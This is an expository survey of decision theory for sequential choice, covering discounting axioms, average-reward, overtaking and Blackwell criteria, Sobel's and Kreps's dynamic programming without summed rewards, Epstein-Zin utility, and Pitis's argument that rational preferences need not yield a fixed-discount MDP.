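To make the discount B(c) constant, Epstein must also assume that the agent's ranking of lotteries over the first two periods does not depend on later consumption. He notes that this assumption looks mild but has a severe effect, because it prevents consumption from influencing impatience. Without it, expected utility, stationarity and easy planning together still allow the discount to vary with consumption.

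### Treating every period alike

An agent that prefers to have a bad day later rather than sooner does not treat all periods alike. This may be harmless when the periods are parts of one robot's working life, but in economics they often represent generations. The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey called discounting "ethically indefensible" in 1928, and Lauwers quotes Koopmans admitting to an ethical preference for neutrality between generations.

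One might hope to restore equal treatment by giving up stationarity, the most disputed of the postulates. Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, examined what other sets of axioms imply about impatience. His best-known result, which he credited to Menahem Yaari, is that no complete and transitive ranking of streams can satisfy all of these conditions:

- Continuity.
- Sensitivity to every period: raising the payoff in some period, and lowering it in none, makes a stream better.
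- Equal treatment: swapping the payoffs of two periods makes no difference.

Equal treatment, continuity and sensitivity cannot all hold if we count two streams as close when they nearly agree over a long enough beginning. Equal treatment makes (1, 0, 0, 0, …) as good as (0, 1, 0, 0, …), (0, 0, 1, 0, …), and so on. These streams approach (0, 0, 0, …) as the 1 moves later, so continuity makes (0, 0, 0, …) at least as good as (1, 0, 0, …). But sensitivity makes (0, 0, 0, …) worse.

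Epstein later objected that this notion of closeness already neglects the distant future. However, Lauwers states the theorem for Koopmans's notion, in which streams are close only if they nearly agree in every period, and the conflict remains.

Dropping continuity does not help either. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no utility function satisfies the other two conditions. Rankings that satisfy both do exist, but the existence proof relies on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assert that an object exists without constructing it. Lauwers and William Zame showed that this reliance is unavoidable, so nobody can write down an explicit rule for a complete ranking of this kind or program an agent to follow it.

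Someone who insists on equal treatment therefore has to leave some pairs of streams unranked or ignore some improvements. Ranking streams by their worst period, for example, is complete and treats all periods alike, but it makes (0, 1, 1, 1, …) no better than (0, 0, 0, 0, …). Koopmans accepted the discount, and in his Nobel lecture he called its effect on distant generations "perhaps a pity, but not a sin".

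### Three ways to avoid a discount

The *average-reward* criterion ranks policies by their gain, the long-run expected reward per step:

gain = limit of (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)/T as T grows

The long-run average has the aggregator V(u, U) = U, so utility in the first period does not affect the value of the stream. This violates Koopmans's sensitivity postulate, though the criterion satisfies his other postulates, at least for bounded streams with a long-run average. No finite beginning affects the value either, so a robot that breaks dishes for its first thousand years and then works perfectly is ranked equal to one that works perfectly from the start.

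Under the *overtaking* criterion, one stream is at least as good as another if, from some date onward, its running total is never lower. This criterion satisfies equal treatment, stationarity and sensitivity to every period, but it is incomplete because it doesn't rank two streams whose totals keep overtaking each other. The rule that Bowling and colleagues use for endless processes also leaves such streams unranked. The overtaking criterion violates continuity too. A single payoff of 1 is better than 0 forever but worse than ε forever for every positive ε, so the ranking reverses when ε reaches 0.

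An agent can be slightly impatient even without a discount. Let A be (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and B be (0, 1, 0, 1, …). Asheim and colleagues report that any ranking that is stationary, sensitive to every period and able to compare these two streams must prefer A, whose first reward comes earlier. To see why, suppose B is at least as good as A. By stationarity, (1, B) is then at least as good as (1, A). But (1, B) is A, and (1, A) is better than B because it has a 1 instead of a 0 in the first period and is otherwise identical. So A is better than B, which contradicts the assumption.

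The third criterion comes from the mathematician David Blackwell. A policy is *Blackwell optimal* if it maximises the discounted return for every discount factor above some threshold below 1. In the fork from the first section, where going left gives a reward of 1 immediately and going right gives a reward of 2 a step later, going right is Blackwell optimal with a threshold of 0.5. Using the same idea to rank streams violates continuity for the same reason as overtaking, and it can also leave streams unranked.

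To see how the criteria differ, suppose a robot can get a reward of 1 per step in a workshop. It can reach the workshop by a short corridor, which takes one step without reward, or a long one, which takes 1,000. Or it can do a job that gives an immediate reward of 10 but damages a wheel, so that it gets only 0.9 per step from then on.

| Plan | Gain | Bias | Return at γ = 0.99 | Return at γ = 0.999 |
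|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor | 1 | −1 | 99 | 999 |
| Long corridor | 1 | −1,000 | 0.004 | 368 |
| Damaging job | 0.9 | 9.1 | 99.1 | 909.1 |

The two corridors are equal under the average-reward criterion but differ in *bias*, which is the sum of the differences between each reward and the gain. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) describes the bias as a supplement for comparing policies that have the same gain but earn different rewards before they settle down.

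For γ close to 1, the discounted return is approximately gain/(1 − γ) + bias. As γ approaches 1, any difference in gain outweighs any difference in bias. Blackwell's criterion therefore compares gains first, then biases, then finer terms if there is still a tie. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) traces this sequence of criteria to Arthur Veinott, who showed in 1969 that the number of states limits the number of comparisons needed.

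In the example, both the Blackwell and overtaking criteria rank the short corridor first, the long corridor second and the damaging job last. The short corridor becomes optimal once γ exceeds about 0.9901. The long corridor beats the job only when γ exceeds about 0.9999.

With finitely many states and actions, a Blackwell optimal policy always exists, as *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) notes. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates the reason. The discount factors from 0 to 1 divide into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal stationary policy, and the policy for the interval nearest 1 is Blackwell optimal. It also maximises the average reward. So in a finite MDP, the gaps in the ranking do not prevent the agent from finding a best policy.

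An example from Lauwers shows that with infinitely many states they can. Generations that live off a forest can harvest it sustainably and get 0.25 each, forever. Or n generations can hold back and get 0.1 each. The next n then get 1 each and use up the forest, leaving 0 for everyone later. The longer the first generations hold back, the more later generations get 1.

With γ = 0.99, the best plan destroys the forest after about 160 generations. Its discounted average is 0.3025, against 0.25 for the sustainable plan. With γ = 0.999, the best plan destroys the forest after about 1,600 generations. For every discount factor above about 0.22, the best plan eventually destroys the forest, and raising γ only delays this. Under the average-reward criterion, the sustainable plan scores 0.25 and destroying the forest scores 0. No plan is Blackwell optimal, because the best time to destroy the forest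 keeps getting later as γ rises.

Even in finite problems, the threshold can be hard to use. According to *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025), the known upper bounds on it may be exponentially close to 1, and the running time of algorithms that depend on the discount factor grows as a power of 1/(1 − γ).

Still, the idea has been used in training language models. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to define the goal of answering as accurately as possible and, among equally accurate policies, as briefly as possible. Suppose one policy is right 90% of the time after 100 steps of reasoning, and another is right 80% of the time after 10 steps. If a correct answer earns 1, discounted by γ for every step, the less accurate policy scores higher unless γ exceeds about 0.9987. Above that threshold,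 the more accurate policy scores higher, and length matters only between equally accurate policies.

### Learning to maximise average reward

Average reward suits an agent that runs indefinitely. It ignores how the agent performs at the start, but this may matter little in a factory or a data network. A discount factor γ gives the agent a time horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps for γ = 0.99. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (2026) avoids discounting for this reason when it trains agents to visit states as evenly as possible.

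Learning is harder without a discount. In the discounted Bellman equation, an error in the estimated value of the next state shrinks by a factor of γ when the agent uses it to update the current one, so repeated updates remove the error. The average-reward version is

V(s) + gain = max over a of { R(s,a) + Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′) }

Adding 100 to every V(s) leaves the average-reward Bellman equation true, so updates never remove an error that is the same for every state. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) identifies the main technical obstacle to evaluating policies in this setting: updates aren't guaranteed to shrink the error. It finds that earlier convergence proofs all had caveats, such as assumptions that exclude the basic case where each state has its own separate value.

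The theory of average reward has been catching up. *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence* (2025) gives guarantees after a finite number of steps for Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. Earlier average-reward results mostly covered only behavior in the limit or the total reward lost while learning. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) gives similar guarantees for a method that improves the policy directly. It argues that average reward needs its own theory because results borrowed from the discounted case can break down.

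A common shortcut is to use a discounted algorithm with γ close to 1. The justification, given in *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (2026), is that optimal discounted values, multiplied by 1 − γ, converge to the optimal average reward as γ approaches 1. But errors shrink more slowly as γ rises, and *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) warns that learning may also become unstable.

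Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested how well the shortcut works. They trained five well-known discounting algorithms on 21 tasks with simulated robots and Atari games, modified to run without a time limit. They judged the algorithms by reward per step. All five did badly when the discount factor was large. They also did badly when the experimenters added a constant to every reward, although adding a constant does not change which policy is best in an endless task.

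Approximating a state's value as gain/(1 − γ) + bias suggests why. With a gain of 5 and γ = 0.999, every state has a value near 5,000, and the agent has to detect differences of perhaps 1 or 2 between actions. Subtracting a running estimate of the average reward from each reward removes the large shared term. With this correction, the algorithms improved on many tasks and became insensitive to the constant added to the rewards. Performance still declined as γ approached 1, though much less sharply, so the discount factor remained worth tuning.

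Other researchers have built algorithms that maximise average reward directly. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) adapts a popular discounted method and cites earlier studies in which average-reward algorithms beat their discounted counterparts on simulated robots, especially in long tasks. These methods are still less developed. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a monograph mainly about the discounted and fixed-length cases, notes that average reward often needs substantially different techniques.

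An agent that learns from its own experience also needs an environment where it can recover from mistakes. Under average reward, a mistake doesn't affect the long-run average if the agent eventually recovers, but it can ruin that average if the agent never does. For their tests without resets, Wan and colleagues therefore chose tasks in which the agent can get from almost any state to any other. They mention a simulated one-legged robot that cannot stand up again after a fall. If it falls once while learning and nobody resets it, no algorithm can guarantee a good average.

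## What did Sobel and Kreps show about planning without summed rewards?

Average reward, overtaking and Blackwell optimality avoid discounting, but they still require a numerical reward at every step. In the 1970s, several researchers investigated how much of dynamic programming still works without summing rewards, or without numerical rewards at all. Dynamic programming finds the best continuation from each state and uses it to choose the preceding action. This requires knowing which continuation is better, but perhaps not by how much.

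### A ranking in place of rewards

In *Preference Order Dynamic Programming*, Mitten (1974) replaced the numerical objective with preference relations and gave conditions under which working backwards still finds an optimal sequence of decisions. The method was meant for problems such as public projects, where no simple measure of cost or benefit is adequate. At each stage, a computer presents some alternatives and a person picks the best.

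Suppose a town plans a project in ten stages, with four options and five possible situations at each stage. There are 4¹⁰ sequences of options, more than a million. The planners can make at most 50 choices, one for each stage and situation, by working backwards from the last stage. Each choice is among four options, and the planners have already worked out the best way to continue after each one.

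This shortcut requires that if continuation A is at least as good as continuation B, any action followed by A is at least as good as the same action followed by B. Otherwise, the planners might discard a continuation at stage nine that would have been best after their action at stage eight. A taste for variety violates both this condition and Koopmans's postulate against complementarity.

Sums satisfy the condition, but so do other rules. Suppose the planners can only rate each stage good, fair or poor, and they rank plans by their worst stage. If plan A's worst stage is no worse than plan B's, adding the same first stage to both cannot reverse their order, but it can create a tie. For example, a good continuation and a fair one become equal when a poor stage comes before them.

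### Sobel's endless processes

Mitten's method starts from the last stage, and an endless process has none. Matthew Sobel dealt with endless processes in *Ordinal Dynamic Programming* (1975). Outcomes need no numerical value. The agent only has to rank policies from each state it might be in. Two axioms do most of the work:

- Dynamic consistency: if policy A is at least as good as policy B from every state that may come next, then an action followed by A is at least as good as the same action followed by B.
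- Countable transitivity: if using a rule for n steps and then switching to policy A is at least as good as A for every n, then using the rule forever is at least as good as A.

Sobel proved that an optimal policy exists if and only if some stationary policy is optimal. So if an optimal policy exists, an agent can act optimally by looking only at the current state and ignoring its history.

Pitis, who later based a set of axioms on Sobel's, gives a short version of the proof. It starts with an optimal policy Π, which may depend on the whole history, and π is the rule that Π uses for its first step. If Π is delayed by one step, the agent uses π once and then starts Π from the beginning instead of continuing with the rest of it. Since Π is optimal from every state, restarting it is at least as good as continuing, wherever the first step has led. By dynamic consistency, the delayed plan is therefore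 at least as good as Π today.

The same argument applies to each further delay, so for every n, using π for n steps and then starting Π is at least as good as starting Π immediately. By countable transitivity, using π forever is at least as good too. That policy is stationary because it applies the same rule to the current state at every step.

Sobel's other result concerns policy improvement, a standard way to find good policies. Suppose an agent follows a stationary policy π, but in some states it would rather take a different action once and then return to π. Let δ be the policy that always makes these changes. Using δ once and then π is at least as good as π. By dynamic consistency, using δ twice and then π is at least as good as using δ once and then π, and so on. By countable transitivity, using δ forever is at least as good as π. Sobel proved that policy improvement works for two existing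 procedures, Howard-Blackwell and Eaton-Zadeh. With finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so a series of strict improvements must end.

The average-reward criterion violates countable transitivity. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for every step it works and 0 for every step it idles. Idling once and then working forever has a long-run average of 1, so it is optimal. Delaying this policy by n more steps of idling leaves the average at 1, but idling forever has an average of 0. Always working is an optimal stationary policy, but the proof leads to idling forever, which is the worst policy.

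Some goals that violate the axiom have no optimal policy that is both deterministic and stationary. Suppose a guard robot stands in a hallway between two gates and returns to the hallway after checking either one. Its goal is to keep checking both gates forever. Alternating achieves this, but it requires the robot to remember which gate it checked last. A deterministic rule that looks only at the current state always sends it to the same gate. (Tossing a coin each time would also work.)

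Sobel's theorem does not guarantee that an optimal policy exists. For example, if an agent can choose any number below 1 and prefers larger numbers, no choice is optimal because a larger number is always available. *Axioms and Examples Related to Ordinal Dynamic Programming* (1984), a note by Charles Blair, generalises several of Sobel's results. It also gives examples to clarify how Sobel's 1975 treatment differs from the one in his 1980 article on games.

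### Kreps's utility for whole sequences

Kreps kept numerical utility but did not require it to be a sum of rewards. In *Decision Problems with Expected Utility Criteria, I* (1977), the agent maximises the expected value of an arbitrary utility function on the whole sequence of states. This amounts to applying the vNM axioms to lotteries over trajectories, with no condition linking one step to the next.

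The value of a state no longer makes sense on its own, because utility may depend on how the agent got there. It has to be replaced with V(h), the highest expected utility of the complete sequence, given that it begins with the history h. If s is the last state in h, then

V(h) = max over a of Σ T(s′|s,a) V(h,s′)

where (h,s′) is the history extended by the next state. Unlike the Bellman equation, this one has no reward term, since utility belongs only to the complete sequence.

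For example, suppose a drone's utility is the greatest height it reaches on a flight, in metres. It is now at 200 metres and has one move left. It can climb to 300 metres for certain, or it can try an updraft that lifts it to 500 metres with probability 0.3 and otherwise lets it sink to 100. Its best choice depends on the greatest height it has already reached.

| Greatest height so far | Expected utility of climbing | Expected utility of the updraft |
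|---|---|---|
| 200 | 300 | 0.3 × 500 + 0.7 × 200 = 290 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.3 × 500 + 0.7 × 400 = 430 |

A drone that has already reached 400 metres gains nothing by climbing to 300, so it should try the updraft. If both records are equally likely, the expected utility is 350 for always climbing, 360 for always trying the updraft, and 365 for choosing based on the record.

But the drone needs to track only its current height and its record, not its whole history. With 100 possible heights, there are 5,050 such pairs, compared with up to 10⁴⁰ sequences of 20 heights. Once the state includes the record, summed rewards can represent the goal. The designer can reward the drone for every metre by which it beats its record, so that the rewards add up to the final record minus the initial one. A utility that is not a sum of rewards over the original states may therefore be one over states that include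 more of the history.

In an endless process, a policy can attain the maximum in Kreps's equation at every step and still be bad. Suppose a robot has to water a plant once, at any time. Its utility is 1 if it ever waters the plant and 0 otherwise. As long as it can still water the plant later, V is 1, so waiting one more step does not lower V. But if it waits at every step, its utility is 0.

The opposite problem arises if the robot must never open a certain box. Suppose its policy is to open the box at the first opportunity. This policy has a utility of 0, and so does refraining once and then returning to it. No single change improves the policy, although never opening the box has a utility of 1.

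Kreps's conditions of upper and lower convergence deal with these two problems. Utility is *upper convergent* if the highest utility still possible after n steps always approaches the actual utility as n grows, and *lower convergent* if the lowest utility still possible does. If the robot never waters the plant, the highest possible utility stays at 1 while the actual utility is 0, so this goal is not upper convergent. If it never opens the box, the lowest possible utility stays at 0 while the actual utility is 1, so that goal is not lower convergent.

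A policy is optimal under upper convergent utility if it attains the maximum in the equation at every step, and under lower convergent utility if no single change can improve it. A discounted sum of bounded rewards is convergent in both senses because the total of the remaining discounted rewards shrinks toward zero. Without a discount, sums of rewards that are never positive are upper convergent, and sums of rewards that are never negative are lower convergent. The later paper *Sequential Decision Problems with Expected Utility Criteria. III* (Kreps, 1978) treats related conditions called upper and lower transience.

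### Stationary preferences and their limits

*Decision Problems with Expected Utility Criteria, II* (1977) is about when an agent can ignore its history. When rewards are summed, it can do so if the rewards and transition probabilities stay the same over time. With an arbitrary utility function, its preferences must also be stationary, which roughly means that two histories ending in the same state must lead to the same ranking of what may follow. The drone's preferences violate this condition if its state is only its height, but not if its state includes its record.

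Kreps studied when this condition, combined with convergence or transience, makes stationary policies optimal, and how it simplifies policy improvement. But he also gave an example showing that his definition of stationarity is inadequate for generalisations of average reward. The guard robot illustrates this kind of difficulty. What has happened so far does not change which continuations achieve its goal, so its preferences look stationary, yet no deterministic stationary policy is optimal. Convergence does not help, because the robot can still either succeed or fail after any number of steps. Nor does it help with a long-run average that the agent can still raise or lower after any number of steps.

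Later work found other axioms for undiscounted problems. Jonsson (2022), in *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes*, describes a finite MDP in which the agent makes one real choice, between these reward streams:

- A = (2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …)
- B = (c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …)

If c is between 0 and 2, the two running totals keep overtaking each other, so no policy is optimal under the overtaking criterion. Under average reward, A and B are equally good even if c is a million. The *average overtaking* criterion averages A's lead in the running totals over time. That lead alternates between 2 − c and −c, so its average is 1 − c, and A is better if c is below 1.

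Jonsson's axioms require a preference to treat all periods alike, to be sensitive to each of them, and to satisfy Koopmans's stationarity. Two more axioms concern cutting streams off after a finite time and adding the same stream to both options. Jonsson proves that if such a preference ranks a policy best among stationary policies, that policy is also best among them under average overtaking. This answers part of the question Kreps's definition left open, but only for expected rewards, so it does not cover risk-averse agents.

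### When the agent learns the outcome

Kreps's utility for sequences lets the past matter in any way, but it gives each sequence a single number. Two processes that produce the same sequences with the same probabilities must therefore be equally good. Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, dropped this requirement. In their theory, an agent may care when it learns the outcome, even if it cannot use the information.

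They represent each option as a *temporal lottery*, a probability tree that shows when each chance event happens as well as what it leads to. The agent satisfies independence for lotteries that resolve at the same date, and it is dynamically consistent. But it need not treat a coin flip today and a coin flip next year as the same lottery, even if the prizes and payment dates are identical. The resulting utility has the form

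U(now) = W(x, expected U(next))

where x is the current payoff. This is Koopmans's recursion with the expected utility of the future in place of a known one.

The shape of W determines whether the agent prefers to learn the outcome early or late. If the agent learns the outcome before receiving x, its utility is the average of W over the possible futures. If it learns the outcome afterwards, its utility is W of the average future. The two are equal if W is linear in its second argument. If W curves upwards, the agent prefers to know early, and if W curves downwards, it prefers to know late.

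The best-known example is the utility function that Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin published in 1989. If c is current consumption and V′ is the value of the next period, then

V = [(1 − β)c^(1−ρ) + βM^(1−ρ)]^(1/(1−ρ)), with M = (E[V′^(1−α)])^(1/(1−α))

Here β is the weight on the future, and M is the certain value that is as good as the uncertain V′. The parameter α measures dislike of risk, and ρ measures dislike of consumption that varies over time. The usual discounted sum uses one parameter for both, so someone who strongly dislikes gambling must also strongly dislike a year of saving followed by a year of plenty. Epstein-Zin utility separates the two, and it reduces to the discounted sum when α = ρ.

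To see how timing affects value, suppose someone will consume 4 tomorrow and either 16 or 1 the day after, depending on a fair coin. They cannot save or change their plans. Let β = ½, ρ = 0 and α = 1. The value of a day is then the average of that day's consumption and M, where M is the geometric mean of the two equally likely values that may follow. The last day's value is its consumption.

- If they see the coin today, tomorrow's value will be (4 + 16)/2 = 10 or (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. The geometric mean of these is 5.
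- If they see the coin only after tomorrow's consumption, then M = √(16 × 1) = 4, and tomorrow's value is (4 + 4)/2 = 4.

Both processes lead to (4, 16) or (4, 1) with equal probability, so no utility function on sequences can distinguish them. Yet this person values the process where they see the coin early at 5 and the other at 4. Value scales in proportion to consumption, so they would give up to a fifth of all their consumption to see the coin early.

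The estimate is even larger for a widely used model. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) cite a finding by Epstein, Emmanuel Farhi and Tomasz Strzalecki that consumers in the model would give up about 30% of their lifetime consumption to have all risk resolved early, even though the information would be of no practical use to them. This seems implausibly high for real people.

Still, it can be reasonable to care about when uncertainty is resolved. *Anxiety and Decision Making with Delayed Resolution of Uncertainty* (1999) argues that a reflective decision maker may want to include the anxiety of waiting in a gamble's utility. Someone awaiting a medical result may want it sooner even if no treatment depends on it. The experiments in *Temporal Risk Resolution* measure such attitudes with lotteries that pay on a fixed date but resolve either now or later. An artificial agent may not feel anxiety,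 but it might need to represent the anxiety of the people it serves.

Epstein-Zin preferences have a more troubling consequence. Keep the same parameters and compare two options, each with one coin flip before tomorrow:

| Option | Today | Tomorrow, heads | Tomorrow, tails | Value if heads were certain | Value if tails were certain | Value before the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 16 | 1 | 10.25 | 2.75 | 4.25 |
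| B | 0 | 20 | 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 5 |

Option A is better whichever way the coin lands, but the person prefers B. This violates *monotonicity*, the condition that an option must be at least as good overall if it is at least as good however chance turns out. Kochov (2015), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility*, reports that only a few Epstein-Zin specifications satisfy monotonicity. He proves that the others also violate stationarity once it applies to uncertain streams, as in Epstein's theorem. So an agent that separates risk from time usually has to give up one of the conditions that made discounting look rational.

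Kubler, Selden and Wei (2019) describe the trade-off more generally in *Time Consistency, Temporal Resolution Indifference and the Separation of Time and Risk*. They find that no existing model of dynamic preferences always combines dynamic consistency, indifference to when uncertainty is resolved, and separate attitudes to risk and time. They also identify special conditions under which one model has all three properties when a consumer chooses how much to save and how to invest the savings.

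Planning itself becomes no harder in principle. Kreps and Porteus (1979), in *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming*, extended their theory from lotteries to policies in problems with a fixed end date. The agent can still compute the value of each state backwards, using the same functions that represent its preferences:

V(s) = max over a of W(x(s,a), Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′))

Here x(s,a) is the payoff from taking action a in state s. Standard dynamic programming results then give conditions under which a memoryless policy is optimal. The agent can still plan one step at a time without summing rewards or assigning a single utility to each sequence.

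### How little an optimal policy requires

*Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2024) returns to Mitten's question for data from human comparisons, which is common in training language models. Theoretical guarantees for learning from such data usually assume that some reward function generated the preferences, but this paper does not. Its agent ranks lotteries over fixed-length trajectories, and the environment may depend on the entire history. Mitten instead assumed a separate ranking of continuations for each state, which is harder to collect from people who watch whole trajectories or segments of them.

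A policy is optimal if it is best after every history that can occur. Complete and transitive preferences alone do not guarantee that such a policy exists. In a simplified version of their counterexample, an agent decides whether to press a button, a light turns red or green with equal probability, and the agent decides again. The agent wants to press as often as possible if it is certain that it did not press at first and the light turned green, and otherwise as rarely as possible. Green is not certain at the start, so the best plan then is never to press. But if the light turns green, pressing becomes better, so no policy is best both before and after the light changes.

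A weak form of independence, which Colaço Carr and colleagues call consistency, rules out this reversal. It requires that if B is at least as good as A, B remains at least as good after each is mixed with the same third lottery. Full independence also forbids the mixing from turning a strict preference into a tie. The weak form allows such ties, much as ranking by the worst stage does.

Their main theorem is that if a preference is complete, transitive and weakly independent, then some deterministic policy is optimal. To show that a policy is optimal, it is enough to check that, after every possible history, the agent could not do better by taking some other action and then returning to the policy. The theorem does not require continuity or full independence, and without those two axioms, even a reward that depends on the whole history may be unable to represent the preference.

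For example, suppose a hospital robot prefers any policy with no chance of a disaster to any policy with some chance. Among safe policies it maximises expected utility, and among risky ones it minimises the probability of disaster. An optimal policy exists, but full independence fails because the robot prefers a fast safe policy to a slow safe one, yet is indifferent between them once each is mixed with the same small chance of disaster. The example also shows that a goal can have an optimal policy without being sensible. If every available policy carries some risk of disaster, as is usual in practice, the robot will accept endless delays for the slightest reduction in risk.

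An optimal policy may also need more memory than the agent has. Colaço Carr and colleagues consider agents that see only certain *features* of their history, such as the last few observations. Under the conditions of their theorem, such an agent has an optimal policy if and only if all possible histories of the same length with the same features share an optimal action. The drone fails this test if it sees only its height, because at 200 metres it should climb with one record and try the updraft with the other.

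This test is hard to carry out, so Colaço Carr and colleagues also give a condition that is easier to check. First, the goal must depend only on how often the agent takes each action with each feature, weighted by when it does so. Second, the features must contain everything that affects the next observation. Any objective that sums weighted rewards for features and actions meets the first requirement. They acknowledge that the second, which restricts the environment, is strong.

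Economists have extended dynamic programming to values that are not numbers. *Dynamic Programs on Partially Ordered Sets* (Stachurski and Sargent, 2025) describes each policy σ by an operator T_σ. Given a value v for the future, T_σ v is the value of following σ for one step and then receiving v. In an MDP, this is the expected reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. In Kreps and Porteus's theory, W replaces this formula. The lifetime value of σ is the v_σ that satisfies T_σ v_σ = v_σ, because following σ for one step and then forever is the same as following it forever.

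Sobel's two axioms have close counterparts in this framework. The counterpart of dynamic consistency is that every operator must preserve order, so a better future never makes the present worse. The counterpart of countable transitivity is *upward stability*, which means that if T_σ v is at least as good as v, then v_σ is also at least as good as v. Policy improvement follows from upward stability. If a policy τ makes T_τ v_σ at least as good as T_σ v_σ, which equals v_σ, then v_τ is at least as good as v_σ.

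The values only have to be partially ordered, so some pairs may be unranked. For instance, the value of a state can be the whole probability distribution of its return. One distribution is at least as good as another if everyone who prefers larger returns would consider it so. Under this order, a certain return of 5 and an even chance of 0 or 12 are unranked. A policy is optimal only if its value is at least as good as every other policy's, so two unranked policies can leave the agent without an optimal one. Stachurski and Sargent give conditions under which an optimal policy exists, the Bellman equation identifies it, and standard algorithms find it.

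*Dynamic Programming in Ordered Vector Space* (2025) obtains sharper results by assuming that values can also be added and scaled. It proves that optimal policies exist and that the main algorithms converge in applications with risk aversion and with discount factors that vary by state.

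## Do rationality axioms lead to the standard Markov decision process?

Sobel and Kreps found that an agent can often plan one step at a time without summing rewards. In 2019, Pitis asked whether an agent with rational preferences over prospects must be maximising a sum of rewards with a fixed discount. He answered no, starting with an example that no fixed discount fits.

### The cliff

An agent walks along the side of a cliff forever, on one of three parallel paths. At each step it can stay on its path or jump down one level, but it cannot climb back up. Pitis gives its options these utilities, where an agent that jumps from the high path jumps again on the next step, so that it ends up on the low one:

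| Starting path | Jump at once | Stay one step, then jump | Never jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Middle | 80 | 70 | 0 |
| Low | – | – | 100 |

Nothing here looks irrational. The low path is best, and the agent should get there quickly. If it will never jump, it is better off on the high path than on the middle one.

Now suppose that these utilities come from an MDP with one state per path and γ = 0.9. By the Bellman equation, the reward for an action is the utility of taking it minus 0.9 times the utility of what follows:

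- Stay low: 100 − 0.9 × 100 = 10
- Jump from middle to low: 80 − 0.9 × 100 = −10
- Jump from high to middle: 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2
- Stay on the middle path: 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2
- Stay on the high path: 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3

These rewards also determine the value of never jumping. Staying high forever earns −3 per step, for a discounted total of −30, and staying on the middle path earns −2 per step, for a total of −20. The utilities should be 50 and 0, respectively, so the MDP gets both values wrong and ranks the middle path above the high one.

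Changing γ does not help. The reward for staying is 70 − 80γ on the middle path and 60 − 70γ on the high path. The middle path's reward is therefore higher by 10(1 − γ) per step, which always adds up to 10.

The conflict appears when we compare a delayed jump with a gamble between jumping at once and never jumping. On the high path, staying one step and then jumping is as good as a coin flip between the two, since 60 is halfway between 70 and 50. On the middle path, it is as good as a gamble with a 7/8 chance of jumping at once. In an MDP, the probability of jumping at once must equal γ, because one step of delay multiplies the advantage of jumping over never jumping by γ. So the high path requires γ = 0.5 and the middle path requires γ = 0.875. Each gamble involves only options available to the agent in its current state, so the conflict does not depend on hypothetical choices between starting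 states.

### Three more axioms

The cliff is a problem for the MDP only if the agent's preferences are rational. Pitis defines rational preferences by adding three axioms to the vNM axioms. Here aΠ is the policy that takes action a first and then follows Π, and T(s,a) is the lottery over next states after taking a in s.

- Irrelevance of unrealisable actions: if two policies produce the same random process from state s, the agent is indifferent between following one and following the other from s.
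- Dynamic consistency: the agent prefers (s, aΠ) to (s, aΩ) if and only if it prefers (T(s,a), Π) to (T(s,a), Ω).
- Horizon continuity: the utility of following Π for n steps and then switching to Ω approaches the utility of following Π forever as n grows.

Under the irrelevance axiom, what a policy would do in states the agent never reaches doesn't affect the agent's preferences. The axiom became redundant in 2023, when Pitis redefined prospects as random processes.

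Dynamic consistency requires an agent to rank plans the same way just before an action and just after it, while the result is still unknown. Suppose a robot opens a door without knowing which of two rooms is behind it. Opening the door must not change how the robot ranks plans for what to do next. Once it sees the room, it may rank them differently, because a plan that is better on average can be worse in one of the rooms.

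Horizon continuity plays the role of Sobel's countable transitivity, and it excludes several goals that some people would call reasonable. The goal of watering a plant once, at any time, violates it because any finite delay is harmless but never watering the plant is not. The average-reward criterion also violates it. Someone who considers these goals rational should reject horizon continuity.

### From the axioms to a variable discount

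Pitis proves that these axioms lead to a version of the Bellman equation. The proof has four steps:

1. Fix a state s and an action a, so that only the later policy Π varies. There are two ways to score Π: U(s, aΠ), the utility of the whole plan before the action, and E[U(s′, Π)], the expected utility of Π from the next state.
2. By dynamic consistency, both scores rank all later policies in the same order.
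3. A policy can choose at random, so a mixture of two later policies is also a later policy. Both scores value a mixture at the probability-weighted average of its parts, so both are vNM utility functions for the same preference.
4. Two vNM utility functions for the same preference differ only in scale and origin. So one score equals a constant plus a positive multiple of the other.

If we call the constant R(s,a) and the multiple Γ(s,a), the result is

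U(s, aΠ) = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a) E[U(s′, Π)]

This holds for every state and action, but the proof doesn't require Γ to be the same for all of them. Epstein's theorem about consumption had a similar form, with a discount that varied with consumption. Step 3 treats the agent's own randomness as an ordinary lottery. Pitis's 2026 work on random choice avoids this assumption.

Applying the equation repeatedly gives a return in which each reward is multiplied by all the discounts before it:

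R₁ + Γ₁R₂ + Γ₁Γ₂R₃ + …

An ordinary MDP is the special case where every Γ equals a constant γ. Pitis shows that MDPs with bounded rewards and a fixed γ below 1 satisfy all seven axioms (four from vNM and three about planning), as do tasks that end and have γ = 1. The converse is false, as the cliff example shows, so the axioms do not justify the MDP as a general model of rational preference.

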